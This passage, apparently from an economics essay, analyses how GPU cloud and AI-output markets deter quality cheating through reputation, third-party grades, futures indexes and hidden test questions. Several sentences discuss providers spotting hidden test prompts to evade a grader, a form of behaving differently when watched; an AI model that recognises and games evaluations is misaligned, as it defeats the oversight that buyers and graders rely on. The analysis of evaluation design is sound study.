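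If sales are otherwise steady, a share *D* of their total value comes after customers notice, and the rest comes before. By degrading, the provider gains *s* on the earlier sales and loses *m* on the later ones. It stays faithful if

*mD* ≥ *s*(1 − *D*), or equivalently *m* ≥ *s*[(1 + *ρ*)^*T* − 1].

In the running example, *s* is 80 cents per million tokens. The table shows the smallest margin that keeps a provider faithful at a 10% interest rate, if every customer leaves on finding out that it has cheated.

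| Time until customers notice | Customers would otherwise stay | Half would leave each year anyway |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.1 cents | 1.2 cents |
| One month | 0.6 cents | 5.4 cents |
| Six months | 3.9 cents | 39 cents |
| One year | 8 cents | 96 cents |
| Two years | 17 cents | $3.07 |

In the 60% market, an honest provider earns a margin of up to 20 cents. That is enough to deter cheating even if loyal customers take more than two years to notice it, but if half of the customers leave each year anyway, they would have to notice within about three and a half months. If competition cut the margin to 2 cents, those less loyal customers would have to notice within 11 days. Buyers who bargain the price down to cost remove the provider's reason to stay honest. But paying more doesn't guarantee good service, since a dishonest provider can charge the same price.

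High margins ought to attract new sellers, who would compete them away. Klein and Leffler answered that sellers compete by spending on things such as logos and advertising, which are worthless if the firm loses its good name. This spending also makes it expensive to abandon the name.

Reputation deters cheating much less when a provider can cheaply start again under a new name. Suppose a provider sells 1,000 million tokens a month and saves $800 a month by degrading their quality. If a new name, a website and new customers cost $2,000, cheating is profitable whenever customers take more than two and a half months to notice, no matter how large the provider's margin on honest service. This may be why deception seems more common among unofficial resellers, most of whom operate under unclear identities. CoreWeave, by contrast, has a $66.8 billion backlog that it could hardly transfer to a company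 with another name.

### What a grader chooses to reveal

A third party that tests providers and publishes the results can help customers notice poor quality sooner. But a grader that providers pay may prefer to publish very little. Alessandro Lizzeri showed this in a 1999 paper about a monopoly certifier that observes quality perfectly and announces in advance its fee and how much it will reveal.

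The five providers from the discussion of attestation offer service worth $3.00, $2.50, $2.00, $1.50 and $1.00 per million tokens. In this example, they have already paid their costs, and the certifier reveals only that a provider has paid the fee. If buyers expect all five to pay, certified service sells for the average, $2.00, and buyers assume that any provider without a certificate is the worst one, worth $1.00. Every provider, even the best, will then pay up to $1.00 for a certificate, so the certifier can collect $5.00 without telling buyers anything about quality. If it revealed everyone's quality, it could collect at most $2.25, by charging 75 cents to each of the best three.

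The certifier has to reveal more when some service is worth less than it costs to supply. In the 40% market, its best policy is to pass only the faithful providers and charge them $1.00 per million tokens. Trade resumes, but buyers don't learn which faithful providers are better than others, so no provider gains by exceeding the standard. The fee also takes the providers' whole margin, so if they could degrade their service between inspections, they would have no future profit to lose by doing so.

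Competition between certifiers can change this. Under the uninformative certificate, the best of the five providers keeps $1.00 after the fee. A rival certifier could offer to prove that provider's quality for 50 cents, which would leave the provider with $2.50. Once it switched, the average for the other four would fall to $1.75, and the next best would want to switch too. In Lizzeri's model, competition can lead to full disclosure, assuming that certifiers stick to the rules they announce. If certifiers can quietly relax their rules, providers may look for the most lenient certifier, as factories in Gujarat apparently did when they chose and paid their own auditors.

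### ClusterMAX

SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX ratings are the most detailed grades for GPU clouds. For the November 2025 edition, SemiAnalysis rated 84 providers, up from 26 in the first edition, and interviewed more than 140 customers. It compares providers on security, networking, storage, reliability, price and five other criteria. Thirty-seven of the 84 providers earned a grade from Bronze to Platinum, and only CoreWeave earned Platinum.

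Some of the tests are simple. Installing PyTorch, a common library for AI work, took about 3.2 seconds on the best clouds and 41.2 seconds on one Bronze cloud. Downloading a 22-gigabyte software package took less than 10 seconds on the fastest clouds and more than four minutes on many Bronze ones. Reviewers also run a training job across several machines and compare its speed with what the hardware should achieve.

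A provider can get a poor grade for reasons other than slow chips. Nanos, Nishball and Patel's review *Aethir* classed the company as "underperforming" because it had no outside certification of its security controls and made customers fill in a form to buy compute time. A customer who cares only about speed would need to read the review as well as the grade.

In August 2025, SemiAnalysis sent providers its criteria before testing their clusters. Several then rushed to fix security flaws or install software they had never used, and the reviewers penalised those that took too long. This preparation is much less worrying than learning to recognise test prompts, because fixing a security flaw helps every customer. But providers also supply the cluster that is tested, so they could choose their best machines.

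The test lasts about five days, and SemiAnalysis acknowledges that it cannot measure reliability at scale over time. If a good cluster breaks down every 30 days on average and a bad one every 10, the good cluster has an 85% chance of getting through five days without a breakdown, and the bad one has a 61% chance. A clean result is weak evidence because it is only 1.4 times as likely for the good cluster. Customer interviews can fill part of this gap because customers have used the clouds for longer.

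The grades are also relative, so they would stay the same if every cloud declined equally. They can help a buyer choose a provider, but they can't show whether the whole market is getting worse.

SemiAnalysis describes ClusterMAX as independent, but the company has other business with both sides of the market. It sells newsletter subscriptions and maintains rental-price indexes for clients. It also says it has helped AI labs find GPU clouds to rent from and facilitated some of the deals. This gives SemiAnalysis a reason to stay on good terms with large providers, though it doesn't establish that any provider pays for its grade. Its public criteria and long written reviews make an undeserved grade easier to challenge.

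SemiAnalysis also points out that its highest-rated clouds booked nearly $400 billion of future business in the months after the first edition. This is weak evidence that buyers follow the grades, because large, well-run clouds tend to earn good grades and would probably have won big contracts without them.

### How people use an incomplete grade

Even an accurate grade helps only if buyers use it well. Erlei and colleagues tested this in their experiment with ten simulated AI systems, of which three, six or nine were bad. Some participants saw nothing about the systems' quality. Others saw each system's accuracy score but not its data-quality score, which also mattered. A bad accuracy score always meant that the system was bad, but some bad systems could still have good accuracy scores.

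Participants who saw the accuracy score avoided most of the bad systems and made considerably better decisions when three or six systems were bad. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. It was smaller when nine were bad, partly because a high score, like a pass, is weaker evidence of quality when good systems are rare. If a third of bad systems scored well, a high-scoring system would be good 88% of the time with three bad systems, but only 25% of the time with nine.

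The score led participants to choose better systems but did not make them delegate more often. Because the price was fixed, the results don't show whether such a score would also bring good sellers back to a market.

Another group saw both scores in a market with nine bad systems. They could identify the good system, which was right 90% of the time, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to it. They did about 20% worse than if they had always delegated. On average, they did about as well as people who saw only the accuracy score in a market with three bad systems. Removing bad sellers may therefore help buyers as much as giving them complete information.

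Evidence from other markets is mostly encouraging. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and led customers to choose better restaurants. But public report cards in healthcare also made providers selective about which patients they treated. A cloud provider graded on reliability might similarly turn away the workloads most likely to break its machines.

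### Futures on an hour of chip time

Grades matter less if a product is a commodity, so that buyers don't care which seller supplies it. When the exchange company CME Group (2026) announced futures on GPU rental prices in August, it said they would make compute a "standardized, tradable commodity". SemiAnalysis disputes that compute is already a commodity, and reports that customers pay CoreWeave more than its competitors for comparable chips.

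CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out one contract for Nvidia's H100 and another for the B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month, so a one-cent change in the hourly price is worth $7.30. The contracts settle in cash rather than chip time, based on an index of rental prices from the data company Silicon Data.

Suppose a company plans to rent 100 H100s in March and buys 100 contracts at $3.00 an hour. If the index settles at $3.50, the contracts pay $36,500, which covers a 50-cent rise in the company's hourly rent. But if its host raises the price by 80 cents, the company must cover the remaining $21,900 itself. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* raises this problem, since rental prices vary with location and contract terms as well as chip type.

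CME planned to start trading on 5 October 2026, subject to review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures exchanges. It missed that date. Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval in time. Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that Terry Duffy, CME's chief executive, had already objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi was offering a similar product.

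On 23 October, Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By 29 October, the regulator had received more than 100 responses to a consultation, and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). The contracts do not appear to have launched by early December, so they have no trading record to judge them by.

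### What a rental index measures

Silicon Data (2025) launched its H100 index with 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and a method that standardises different H100 configurations. The method makes listings more comparable, but two hosts can advertise identical configurations and run them very differently. Adjusting for that would require measurements of each host's service, which a price list doesn't contain.

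Suppose one host charges $3.00 an hour for an H100, and another charges $2.70 for one that does 10% less work. Both charge the same for a given amount of work. If customers move from the first host to the second, an index that weights hourly prices by sales will fall, even though computing has not become any cheaper. The decline in hidden quality would look like a drop in price.

Other indexes have the same problem. CF Benchmarks collects the on-demand prices that providers and marketplaces publish for one version of the H100. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines observed prices with surveys of contract prices, and uses a weighted average meant to limit jumps when the mix of offers changes.

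A price benchmark can jump substantially when offers are missing from its data, even if no seller has changed a price. In *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations*, Wong (2026) calculated a daily median of asking prices on the marketplace Vast.ai across up to six categories of offer. Removing mostly the cheaper categories shifted the median by about 8% on average. At $3.00 an hour, that shift would be worth about $175 per CME contract. Filling each gap with that category's last known price reduced the error to less than 1%. Wong did not test Silicon Data's index, which draws on more sources.

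Cash settlement avoids another lemons problem. If sellers could settle a futures contract by delivering any H100, they would deliver their slowest, and buyers would offer less. But the possibility of delivery also keeps a futures price close to what the good sells for. *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (Kutler, 2026) quotes the compliance executive Ty Greenberg, who argues that compute lacks this constraint on prices and has no public record of transactions from which to build an index.

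The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) similarly suggests, as a preliminary view, that compute may not yet be interchangeable, standardised or liquid enough. It asks what adjustments for quality would help and how to stop providers from manipulating an index through their posted prices. If a provider's listings made up a tenth of an index, raising them by 50 cents would lift the index by 5 cents, worth $36,500 to someone holding 1,000 contracts. The higher list price would cost the provider little if most of its customers had negotiated their own terms.

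The index's owners have interests of their own. Kutler reports that the trading firm DRW has invested in Silicon Data, and that the index uses data from Compute Exchange, a marketplace that DRW's founder, Don Wilson, helped start. CME's venture arm is also an investor. Wilson says the index is robust and hard to manipulate, partly because it uses prices from many smaller clouds. He may be right, but people without a stake in the contracts should check his claim.

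### Grading the output

In *The Graded Kilobyte*, published in November 2026, Sarantinos proposes trading AI output instead of chip time. Buyers would pay per kilobyte of text, measured after compression with the free program zstd. Repeated text shrinks when compressed, so a provider could not earn much by repeating itself. But plausible, useless text compresses poorly, and a wrong answer can be as long as a right one, so the proposal also needs someone to grade quality.

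The strongest public model would define Grade 100, and other models would receive grades such as 97 or 85. The grader would generate new test questions with known answers and hide them among customers' requests. A grade would describe a provider's output as a whole, without verifying each response. A price index for each grade would then adjust for quality, which an average rental price doesn't do.

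Sarantinos suggests using test questions for about 0.05% of requests. At that rate, collecting the roughly 50 answers needed to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would take 100,000 requests. Detecting a fall to 89% would take about 8.6 million. A large provider would receive that many requests quickly, but a small one might change its model several times first.

The questions also have to look ordinary, so that providers don't notice the test. Generating new questions from a secret starting point prevents providers from memorising the answers. Sarantinos argues that providers can't learn to recognise these questions either, but some of the examples involve invented programming languages, which few customers ask about.

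The pricing could also cause adverse selection among customers, as a flat hourly price for chips can. Buyers would pay nothing for the text they send or for the model's reasoning, so those whose requests are cheap to serve could save money by using a provider that charges by the token. Sarantinos proposes changing the price every few minutes, which would limit the seller's losses but would still charge customers the same price regardless of how much their requests cost to serve.

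Sarantinos is affiliated with a company called Veltisto, and the plan would give firms that grade AI output a margin on everything they resell, so the paper's case for that role may be self-interested. The plan would bar providers from paying for their grades and graders from holding uncovered bets on their own index. But a grader that buys and resells output would still profit by giving a cheap provider too high a grade.

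Sarantinos relies on customers to punish bad grading by leaving, but concedes that they may never find out about it. Klein and Leffler's condition also applies to graders, so the longer their mistakes go unnoticed, the larger the margin needed to keep them honest. Rival graders could expose mistakes sooner by retesting the same providers, provided they did not use the same flawed questions.
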